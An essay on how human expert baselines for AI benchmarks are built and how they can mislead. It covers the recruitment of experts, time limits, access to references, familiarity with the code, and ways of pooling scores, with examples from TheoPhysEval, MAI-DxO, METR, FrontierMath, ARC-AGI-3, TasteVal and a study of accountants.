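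*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from 32 contributors working in theoretical physics. According to the paper, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The paper concludes that the best AI agents now calculate as well as world experts, even in specialised areas.

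The estimate that a "world expert" would need a "day or less" may depend on whether that expert wrote the paper the problem was based on. Many contributors made a problem by changing something in a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they could reuse their notes and code. For one problem about black holes, Suvrat Raju, who helped to organise the project, took about a day to adapt a calculation that he had published with others. The team thinks that other qualified experts would have needed several days to reconstruct the old calculation and then do the new one. It is also hard for someone who already knows a solution to judge how long it would take to find.

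Because GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, this uncertainty hardly affects the main conclusion. No panel of physicists could beat it by more than one problem, and there is reason to think a panel would do worse. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the contributors, they found that the contributors' own solutions were wrong. Those errors are the closest thing to a human score in the paper, and the contributors made them on problems they had chosen themselves.

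The missing human baseline matters more for the weaker systems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems under the same conditions, and the estimates don't show whether a good physicist given a week would do better or worse. They also give no firm basis for comparing the cost of an agent with the cost of a physicist, which requires measuring how long physicists take.

First Proof is a similar challenge that uses unpublished, research-level mathematics problems, but the answers are proofs, which people have to assess. Their assessment can establish that a proof is correct, but not how many mathematicians could have found it or how quickly, so calling the problems research-level remains a judgement by people who know the subject. That judgement is probably good, because mathematicians have long experience of telling an exercise from a research problem, and the people who set the problems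 have no obvious reason to exaggerate when the benchmark is not for sale.

Liu and colleagues call the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam "expert-level", but quote models' scores on them with no expert score for comparison. It isn't obvious what would count as an expert score. One specialist who sat the whole exam would probably fail it, while a large team of specialists matched to the questions might do well, and either result could be reported as the score of "human experts". Zhang, Knight and colleagues had ten people without a science background answer some of the questions, but stopped early because a few participants had found the questions online. A novice score like this is useful for other purposes, but it can't show whether a model has reached expert level.

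Benchmarks that have baseliners can also include estimates. METR has no reliable human times for some of its tasks, so it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the tasks worked.

### Who accepts the invitation

Evaluators mostly recruit the experts they can reach, which statisticians call convenience sampling, rather than listing everyone in the reference population and inviting a random sample. Chandra and colleagues write that the organisers "invited experts they knew". The list of authors reflects this. Of the 32 people who contributed problems, 21 work at Indian institutions, including eight at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences, where Raju is based. A team in Princeton or Beijing would have recruited a different group and probably ended up with a different mix of problems.

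Convenience affects the choice of baseliners in the same way. Zhang, Gu and colleagues recruited the casual players in their poetry study from what they call an internal network, and the study grew out of a classical Chinese culture club at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. ByteDance found its contributors through direct registration, referrals and outside suppliers. Friends of researchers at good universities are likely to be capable, so a convenience sample can easily be better than the profession it represents.

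The very best experts are the least likely to agree to take part. As David Rein found with GPQA, people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and don't need the money. SciPredict's team spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on building its questions, or about $46 an hour if all the money went to the experts. This is decent pay for a doctoral student but is unlikely to tempt a senior professor or a law firm partner. The work also carries no prestige, and a low score might be embarrassing, though most studies keep individual results anonymous.

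Another obstacle is that hardly anyone is qualified to answer questions at the edge of a field. Chandra and colleagues think that only a small number of experts had both the physics and the numerical skills for the black-hole problem. Some of those experts wrote the paper the problem is based on, and one of them had already worked out the answer. The person best able to answer a research-level question is often the one who set it, and so can't be a baseliner.

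Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, of whom 200 would score above 50% on a test and 800 would score below. The evaluators invite all of them. If 2% of the stronger group and 10% of the weaker group accept, the panel has four people from the stronger group and 80 from the weaker. The stronger group makes up 20% of the field but only about 5% of the panel. If the two groups average 60% and 40%, the average is 44% for the whole field and 41% for the panel, so a claim about the average expert is only slightly off. But a model that scores 50% beats 80% of the field and 95% of the panel.

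These invented numbers show that leaving out the top group changes an average only a little but a high percentile a lot, so claims about high percentiles need more care. One such claim is the virology result, in which a model beat 94% of the experts. If leading virologists were underrepresented, the true figure for the profession would be lower, though the panel would have to be very lopsided for it to be as low as 50%. A claim that a model beats the best human is even more sensitive to recruitment, since it depends on whether one person agreed to take part.

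### What a modest panel can show

A panel doesn't have to include the world's best or represent a profession to be informative. SciPredict's 39 people, mostly scientists with doctorates, got about four in five of these predictions wrong. Compared with their results, a model's score of 26% looks like a respectable attempt at a very hard task, whereas on its own it would look like a plain failure.

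Some findings would probably hold with a different panel. Sehwag and colleagues asked the baseliners to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The baseliners' accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20%, whatever rating they gave. More eminent scientists might have scored 30% overall instead of 20%, but there is little reason to expect them to be worse at judging which results they can predict. For someone deciding which experiments to run, this difference between people and models matters more than the average scores.

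Readers can also adjust for a modest panel. Anyone who thinks professional poets would outdo university enthusiasts can treat the enthusiasts' 48% as a low estimate of what experts can do, and conclude that Gemini 3 Pro's 36% was some way below expert level. Anyone who thinks GDPval's managers are better than ordinary office workers can read a 50% win rate against them as better than the average office worker. A somewhat better panel would not reverse a model's 40-point lead over a decent one, but a few different recruits could erase a lead of three points.

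The adjustment is possible only if the evaluators describe the panel, which small studies often do better than large companies. The poetry study publishes the highest, lowest and median score of its ten enthusiasts on every task. OpenAI's announcement of o1 doesn't specify whether the chemists on its panel were professors or recent graduates. Describing a panel takes almost no effort once the people have been recruited. SciPredict covers its baseliners' degrees, fields and main countries in three sentences.

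## How time, tools and familiarity change the experts' score

The same panel of experts can get very different scores depending on how evaluators test it. People do better with reference books and plenty of time, and worse on a project that somebody else started. Evaluators rarely vary these conditions on purpose, because experts are expensive to hire, but a few studies suggest how much each one matters.

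### Reference materials

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a medical system in which one language model plays five doctors who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. One argues against the leading theory, and another objects to expensive tests.

Microsoft's researchers test diagnosis on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file answers these requests. Another model scores the final diagnosis from one to five, and four or five counts as correct.

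*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, compared MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, with 21 physicians from the United States and Britain who had a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly while spending a fifth less on tests, and its most accurate version reached 85.5%.

Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The published cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They wanted to measure what the physicians could do by themselves, but acknowledged that physicians at work are free to look things up, read textbooks and ask colleagues.

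In October 2026 Microsoft's team published a new study in *Science*, this time including physicians who had references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for both conditions:

| Study and cases | References for physicians | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, NEJM cases | None | 20% | 80–86% |
| 2026 study, NEJM cases | None | 22% | 83% |
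| 2026 study, NEJM cases | Textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |
| 2026 study, emergency cases | Not stated | 47% | 80% |

The comparison within the 2026 study is a better measure of how much references help than the 16-point gap between the preprint's 20% and the later 36%. Physicians in the 2026 study scored 22% without references and 36% with them, a difference of 14 points. In the preprint, physicians saw only the 56 most recent of the 304 NEJM cases, and the later study may have used a different selection of cases and different physicians. Even the 14-point difference could partly reflect differences between people, since EconoTimes doesn't say whether the same physicians worked under both conditions. But the two scores without references are so close that the other changes between the studies probably mattered little.

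Some of the 14 points may also come from physicians looking up the answer rather than working it out. The physicians with references could search the internet, according to a South Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). Unless the researchers blocked the journal's cases, a determined physician could have found the case being tested.

Access to references raised the physicians' accuracy by almost two-thirds and cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. News reports gave different figures depending on which comparison they used. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the comparison with references and described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. 박 opened with the figure for physicians without references, which was 3.7 times.

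The choice of cases mattered about as much. On the emergency cases, physicians scored 11 points higher than on the NEJM cases with references, and the AI scored three points lower, so its lead fell by another 14 points, to 33. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe a second set of cases drawn from anonymised hospital records, which are closer to hospital discharge notes. NEJM picks difficult and instructive cases, so they are a poor guide to how often doctors are wrong. Still, MAI-DxO was well ahead of the physicians in every row of the table.

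### Time

The physicians in the preprint had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours each. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so the group might have scored higher if asked to take as long as they liked over ten cases, though they would have been unlikely to reach 80%.

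RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, shows a much larger effect of time. It has seven difficult research-engineering tasks in machine learning, such as making a program run faster, and better solutions earn higher scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises Stanford HAI's account of the result. With a budget of two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

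The ratio of human to AI scores rose eightfold between the two time budgets, from one-quarter to two. The humans' scores would have risen eightfold if the agents' had stayed flat, and sixteenfold if the agents' had doubled. People presumably spend much of the first two hours reading the code and getting something to run, which an agent does in minutes.

The 32-hour human score is the best of several eight-hour attempts, not the result of one person working for four days. Some of the humans' gain therefore comes from having more people try.

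The agents of that period made poor use of extra time. In METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked at why agents failed on a wider set of software tasks. Of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating actions that had already failed. Another 30 hours would not help an agent stuck in such a loop. The same problem caused only 2 of 32 failures by the newer o1.

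RE-Bench's 32-hour result dates from 2024, and later estimates of AI systems' time horizons suggest it is out of date. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's at about 110 minutes in 2025. Nine months after their paper first appeared, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under two hours to over 20 hours. These figures come from a mixture of tasks, so they don't show how much time people would need to overtake an agent on RE-Bench today, but it is likely to be much more than in 2024.

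A pass mark can also depend on how long the experts worked. To include RE-Bench in their time-horizon estimates, Kwa and colleagues had to turn its scores into successes and failures. They counted an agent as successful if it reached the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If they had used people's scores after two hours, the same agents would have passed more often.

### Knowing the code

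Baseliners are usually unfamiliar with the project when they start a task, whereas most professionals work mainly on projects they already know. METR measured the difference on a small set of real issues from its own software. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the maintainers, who look after that code.

This matters for time horizons because METR's statistical model predicts an agent's success from the time people need:

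probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h. The paper's 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms.

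If a maintainer fixes an issue in 20 minutes, the formula predicts that o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes, will succeed 81% of the time. A contractor would need between 100 minutes and six hours for the same issue, for which the formula predicts success rates of 52% and 26%. When METR ran AI agents on its issues, the agents did worse than predicted from the maintainers' times, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times.

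Contractors' times seem to be better for predicting what an agent can do, probably because the agent is also new to the code. METR says its human times are for people who know the field but not the particular project. Maintainers' times are more useful for estimating what an agent is worth to the code's owners. An agent that fixes the issue has done what METR would count as up to six hours of work but has saved the maintainer only 20 minutes. The choice also affects forecasts, because slower baseliners give every agent a longer time horizon.

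The factor of 5 to 18 probably overstates the effect of familiarity, because the maintainers may also have been better engineers than the contractors. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. Timing the same contractors on their first and twentieth issues in one codebase would separate familiarity from skill, although METR would have to pay them for the issues in between.

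The humans in OpenAI's GDPval have the advantage of familiarity, so a model could do relatively badly against them and well against METR's contractors even if it is no better at software than at office work.

### Pay, motivation and giving up

METR's skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, taken from RE-Bench and a larger collection called HCAST. On tasks lasting 30 seconds or less, 236 of 249 human attempts succeeded.

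A failed attempt doesn't always mean that the task was too hard. Writing for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors says that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. Pay can cause such failures. Suppose baseliners earn a bonus for every task they solve, and one of them has spent three hours on a task that needs another five. If a new task takes two hours on average, it makes sense to abandon the old one. The evaluators then record a failure on a task that the person could have finished.

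Paying by the hour removes that temptation but gives people little reason to hurry, so their times may be too long. Bonuses can also make people more persistent if each person has to answer a fixed set of questions. David Rein thought bonuses had this effect on GPQA's outsiders.

METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Suppose ten people try a task. Five finish, after two, three, four, five and six hours, and the other five stop at six hours without finishing. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times (the fifth root of their product), which is 3.7 hours. But only half the group finished within six hours, so a typical member needs at least that long. METR's author agrees that the measured times would be longer if a failed attempt of X hours were treated as evidence that the task takes more than X hours.

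The irrelevance of the failures only partly justifies leaving them out. Even if people quit at random, slow workers have more hours in which to quit, so those who finish will be faster than average. But counting every failure as unfinished work could overcorrect. If a baseliner does the whole job and then submits the wrong file, the recorded time is still about how long the job took. For many tasks, the right figure is probably somewhere between the results of the two methods.

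METR's contractors succeeded only about half the time on these longer tasks, so the 50% success rate that defines a "50% time horizon" is close to what humans achieved on them. Agents also give up on tasks. Kwa and colleagues attributed 16 of o1's 32 failures to abandoning the task too early.

### Banning AI assistance

Microsoft's researchers barred physicians from using language models in their 2025 study of MAI-DxO because a physician who typed every finding into the system and copied its answer would score about as well as the system. The study would then be comparing MAI-DxO with itself.

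The drawback of a ban on AI tools is that baseliners may have to work in a way they no longer do elsewhere. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. A ban therefore didn't change how most people worked, but it was probably already artificial for programmers and becomes more so every year.

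People who are used to AI may also do worse without it than they did before they had it. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to help spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so it is weak evidence of lost skill. If the effect is real, though, experts tested without AI in 2030 will set a lower baseline than they would have in 2020, and part of AI's apparent progress against them will be due to their decline.

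Letting experts use AI raises the separate question of whether the person adds anything. Physicians using MAI-DxO might score below the 83% it gets alone. According to Margondai and colleagues, experiments show that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone, because they overrule good advice or accept bad advice. Most of these experiments used much simpler systems than today's, so the finding may not carry over. Evaluators could find out by testing people with AI as well as the usual two groups, people alone and AI alone. They would have to name the AI, because a baseline set with one year's model would be out of date the next.

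### Equal conditions or normal ones

Some of these choices reflect a disagreement about what makes a comparison fair. One view is that the human and the machine should have the same information, time and tools, since otherwise the result depends on resources as well as ability.

The International Mathematical Olympiad shows why this can matter. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then ran for days. In 2025, as Margondai and colleagues recount, the company's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points and a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The 2024 result showed that machines could solve such problems, but only the 2025 result supports the claim that a machine performed like a gold medallist.

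Equal conditions are harder to define outside a contest. MAI-DxO and the physicians in the preprint got their information through the same kind of exchange, and the physicians could not look anything up. But a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of medical writing, so a ban on books handicaps the physician far more. Giving both the same budget would put the physician at an even greater disadvantage. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of a diagnosis at about 15 cents, which would buy about five seconds of a physician's time at $100 an hour.

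The other view is that each side should work as it normally would. A physician would then have references, colleagues and the option of referring the patient to a specialist. This comparison tests whether a hospital would get better diagnoses by using the system. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital teams, and point out that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases. 박 relays the same objection from the technology site TechCrunch, which is that the physicians in the 2026 study were internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or teams handle cases like these in real hospitals.

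The benchmark's answer key consists of diagnoses from published hospital cases, so in nearly every case some team of doctors with enough time and equipment must have reached the right answer. This doesn't show that such teams are always right, because journals have little use for a case that nobody solved. The 36% is the score of a generalist working alone with references, and it is little guide to what medicine can achieve. Yet Microsoft announced the result under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which suggests a comparison with what medicine can achieve.

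Normal conditions also vary from place to place. In a remote clinic with no specialist within reach, the realistic alternative to MAI-DxO is a generalist with an internet connection, so the 36% is a reasonable baseline for hard cases. At a large teaching hospital, the alternative is a team, which the study did not test.

For a claim as broad as "better than doctors", normal conditions are the better choice, since most readers will imagine doctors at work, not taking a closed-book exam. The AI should work under normal conditions too. In the benchmark it questions a language model that answers promptly in clinical terms, while real patients forget things and wander off the subject. The preprint also had no healthy patients, so its results can't show how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients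 will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. According to EconoTimes, the company has not given a start date.

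## How many experts' results become one number

Evaluators have to turn a grid of results, with a row for each baseliner and a column for each question, into one score. Suppose five experts answer true-or-false questions, and each has a 60% chance of being right on any question, independently of the others. Their average score is 60%. If the evaluators mark the majority answer instead, the score is 68%. If they count a question as solved when at least one expert is right, the score is 99%. A report could call any of these the score of "human experts".

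Voting helps only when most of the group tends to be right. On harder questions, where each expert has a 40% chance of being right, the vote scores 32%, below the average, while the at-least-one rule still gives 92%.

### Comparing like with like

The at-least-one figure is a pooled score, the share of tasks solved by at least one person or team in a group. Each way of summarising people has a counterpart for AI systems:

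| Human summary | What it describes | Matching AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | One expert picked at random | Average over single attempts |
| Median individual | The expert in the middle of the ranking | A typical single attempt |
| Best individual | The top performer on this panel | Best of the same number of runs, picked the same way |
| Team | People working together on one answer | Agents working together on one answer |
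| Majority vote | The panel's most common answer | Most common answer among the same number of samples |
| Pooled score | What somebody in the group could solve | Share of tasks solved in at least one of the same number of attempts |

Researchers call the last AI measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, so pass@1 is the score from a single attempt.

A claim that a model beats most experts has to be tested against the experts' median score rather than their average. If four experts score 20% and a fifth scores 90%, their average is 34%. A model that scores 30% is below that average but ahead of four of the five experts.

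"Best of N" can mean different things. *AgentFugue* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, uses it to mean the answer from the agent that reports the highest confidence, which may be wrong even when a less confident agent is right. OpenAI got o1's 93% on AIME in a similar way. Pass@k is more generous because it counts a success if any attempt is right, even if nobody could have told which one. That is realistic when answers are easy to check, such as proofs a computer can verify, but otherwise it overstates what a user would get.

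Pooled human scores have the same weakness, and guessing also inflates them. Eight people guessing at random on GPQA's four-option questions would have a pooled score of 90%.

Summarizing human and AI results differently can make a model look much better than people when it isn't. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares human and AI ratings of how exposed public-sector tasks are to AI. An individual reviewer's ratings had an average correlation of 0.66 with the reviewers' consensus, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The combined ratings of several models had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of seven reviewers, but the combined ratings of eight other reviewers did slightly better, at 0.89.

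*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to use the same metrics for people and models wherever possible. In the invented results of its sample report, the experts average 62%, while the model averages 47% and gets 69% in its best run. A developer who used different metrics could compare the model's best run with the experts' average and claim that the model had beaten the experts.

### What "100%" means on ARC-AGI

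ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that need no specialist knowledge. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 members of the public made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles for the second version, and that 62% of the attempts succeeded. Each puzzle got about seven attempts. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, the chance of all seven people failing a given puzzle would have been about 0.1%, so a 62% success rate for individuals is compatible with a pooled score of nearly 100%. The puzzles did differ in difficulty, but the designers also dropped many candidates.

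The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. The AI score also depends on efficiency. On each level, the human baseline's number of actions is divided by the AI's, and the result is squared, with a cap for very efficient solutions. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%.

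A person who finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25% on this scale, and people who got stuck would lose more points. The average member of the public would therefore also score well below 100%, though surely far above 1%.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two numbers if an even number of people did. The foundation chose the median so that one exceptional player could not set the standard. This baseline leaves out everyone who failed. If five of ten people complete a level, the one with the third-fewest actions sets the baseline, and seven of the ten do worse.

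The method of combining experts' results matters little for the newest models. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that once leading models have understood a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 people and models were close enough in mathematics that who was ahead depended on how the human results were combined. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, then had 300 original problems, ranging from undergraduate level to ones that even Fields medallists find challenging. To set a human baseline, Epoch AI brought about forty people to MIT. Some had a doctorate or were working towards one, and others were undergraduates with strong records in mathematics contests. They worked in eight teams of four or five, each with 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They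 could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

The teams generally solved between three and six problems (13% to 26%), with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium setting, solved five, or 22%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved gives the teams a pooled score of eight, or 35%. Those eight included all five that the model solved.

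o4-mini beat the average team's score but not the teams' combined score. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, and Epoch AI treats the two scores as roughly equal.

The average of 19% is for teams, and an average participant working alone would presumably have solved less. Epoch AI thinks 19% is still low for a well-staffed team. Sixteen of the problems were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had an expert in all four fields. Pooling the teams' results makes up for the missing expertise, but it gives people eight attempts at each problem while the model gets one. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 20% to 30% for human performance on these problems.

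Repeated runs of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so eight runs of o4-mini would be an imperfect match for eight teams. On Tier 4, a separate set of 48 harder problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs and eight in the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them.

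Eight teams with different training probably vary more than that. A pool of different models, which Epoch AI calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink", would be a closer match for them. Epoch AI estimated that the share of the benchmark solved by pooling all its runs of all models would stay below 70%.

Each team also had only 18 to 22 hours of combined working time, or less than an hour per problem, whereas a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem, one for each general problem, and a bonus point for each field in which they solved at least one problem. A team that wanted the $1,000 first prize therefore had reason to skip an easy problem for a harder one in a new field, even if that meant solving fewer in total.

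### Why Epoch AI distrusts its own adjustment

The 23 problems were harder than the benchmark as a whole. About 70% were at research level (Tier 3), compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Only 13% were at graduate level (Tier 2), compared with 40%, and 17% were at undergraduate level (Tier 1), compared with 20%. To correct for this, Epoch AI worked out the success rate in each tier and gave the tiers their weights in the full benchmark:

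reweighted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 rate + 0.4 × Tier 2 rate + 0.4 × Tier 3 rate

This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%, and led Epoch AI to suggest a human baseline of 30% to 50% for the full benchmark. But the same method could be checked on o4-mini, because Epoch AI had already run the model on the full benchmark:

| Basis | Average team | Pooled teams | o4-mini |
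|---|---|---|---|
| 23 competition problems | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| Reweighted to the full benchmark | about 30% | 52% | about 37% |
| Measured on the full benchmark | – | – | 19% |

The reweighting gave o4-mini almost twice its real score. Epoch AI suspects that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than others in the same tiers.

There were also very few problems. The percentages correspond to four in Tier 1, three in Tier 2 and 16 in Tier 3, so each Tier 2 problem is worth 13 points of the reweighted score, more than five Tier 3 problems together. The model's results fit one success in Tier 1 (5 points), two in Tier 2 (27) and two in Tier 3 (5), for a total of 37. If so, most of its score came from the two Tier 2 problems. The teams' pooled score of 52% fits the same successes in Tiers 2 and 3 plus all four Tier 1 problems, so their entire lead over the model may have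 come from three undergraduate-level problems.

O4-mini did slightly better than the average team on the problems they both tried, but comparing the 30% with the model's measured 19% would make the team look well ahead. If reweighting inflated the teams' scores in the same proportion as the model's, the true figures for the full benchmark would be about 15% for the average team and 27% for the pool. This correction is crude, but 15% to 27% seems at least as credible as 30% to 50%.

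### Errors in the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (including Tier 4).

At that rate, about ten of the 23 competition problems would have had errors, unless Epoch AI happened to choose problems with unusually few. The recorded answers to the eight problems that the teams solved were probably right, since people reached them independently. Most of the errors would then be among the other 15. If errors made ten of those impossible to score on, the average team solved 34% of the 13 sound problems, o4-mini 38% and the pool 62%. The order is the same as before, but all the scores are much higher.

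Later models score far above these baselines. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, whose problems are harder than any in the competition. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions, but GPT-6 Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems, which had no known solutions.

### How good is the best of a few people?

When a baseline is the best expert's score, as Stanford HAI's is for MMMU, it depends partly on how many people took the test.

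Suppose skill follows the normal curve and two people take part. The better one is above the average of the two by half the gap between them. The gap between two random people is 2/√π, or 1.13 SD, on average, so the better one is expected to be 0.56 SD above the population's average. For three people the figure is 0.85, as in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*, and it keeps rising, though more and more slowly:

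| People tested | Expected best, in SDs above average | Percentile of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 71st |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80th |
| 8 | 1.42 | 92nd |
| 12 | 1.63 | 95th |

On a test where experts' scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of two experts would score about 58% on average, and the best of twelve about 74%. A model that scored 65% would probably beat the best expert in a study of two and lose to the best in a study of twelve, even if both studies recruited from the same population.

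Some of a winner's lead is usually luck. If the average score is 50%, and skill and luck each account for half of the variance in scores, someone who came first with 74% would score about 62% on average on a similar test. Luck affects a model's average over many runs much less, so comparing that average with the top human score favours the human.

### TasteVal's expert baseline

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best result from a few people on each task. It tests how well people and models choose experiments in AI research and interpret the results. The person or model describes each experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

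Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on a task became its baseline.

The main result is a "compute multiplier", which is 2 if a model needs half as much computing time as the expert baseline to reach the same score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. A second measure compares only the quality of the final results, and Opus 5.5 scores 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. The same runs could therefore support a headline that the model is more than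 twice as good as experts or that it is 14% better.

Both measures compare the best human attempt with an average over six runs of the model, which favours the humans. The 24 experts made 24 attempts, an average of three per task, and the best of three is expected to be 0.85 SD above the average expert. The effect on the multiplier depends on how much experts differ. If an expert one SD above the average needs half as much computing time as the average expert, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as the average (2^0.85).

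On that assumption, Opus 5.5 would be about four times as efficient as the average expert. The older Opus 4.8, with a multiplier of 0.84, falls short of the published baseline but would still be about 1.5 times as efficient as the average expert, or about 2.1 times if one SD were a factor of three. Under either assumption, a model that the benchmark places below expert level would at least match the typical researcher at this work.

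The multiplier's baseline is a little stricter still. For each score, Jaffe and Sherburn use the least computing time that any of the task's experts needed to reach it. One expert can be the fastest to reach the early scores and another the later ones, so the model may be compared with a combination of results that no single expert achieved.

The confidence interval accounts for chance differences between tasks and between the model's runs, but it treats the human baseline as fixed. With the same factor-of-two spread, choosing a different set of three experts per task would typically move the overall baseline up or down by about 20%. That shift alone is too small to explain Opus 5.5's lead, but it makes the lower end of the interval, 1.15, less secure.

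Taking the best attempt is easier to defend here than in FrontierMath, because researchers can see a validation score as they work. A laboratory that gave one task to three people could use that score to keep the best result. It could do the same with three runs of a model much more cheaply, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn also took the best of up to three runs by validation score for some models, which is closer to how they treated the experts.

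### Twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that recruits experts and supplies AI developers with data and benchmarks, published a study of accountants in October 2026. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes 12 licensed American accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. The tasks were four month-end closes, in which the accountants had to find the right figures in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

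Without AI, the accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took half an hour to three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Other recent leading models also scored at or near 100%.

The accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, but these seem to be scores for single attempts, so the range doesn't show how much accountants differ in skill. The requirements built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a score, and the same person might do well on one task and badly on the next.

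The range still gives a rough estimate of how uncertain the 37% is. If attempts were spread evenly between 0% and 90%, their SD would be 26 points. Suppose first that each accountant is perfectly consistent, so their averages vary as much as the attempts do. The standard error of the group's average is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 26/√12, or 7.5 points. With only 12 people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors each way, from roughly 20% to 54%.

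At the other extreme, all the accountants are equally good and the differences in their scores are luck. If each made four attempts, their averages would have a standard deviation of 13 points, and the interval would run from about 29% to 45%. The right answer is probably somewhere in between.

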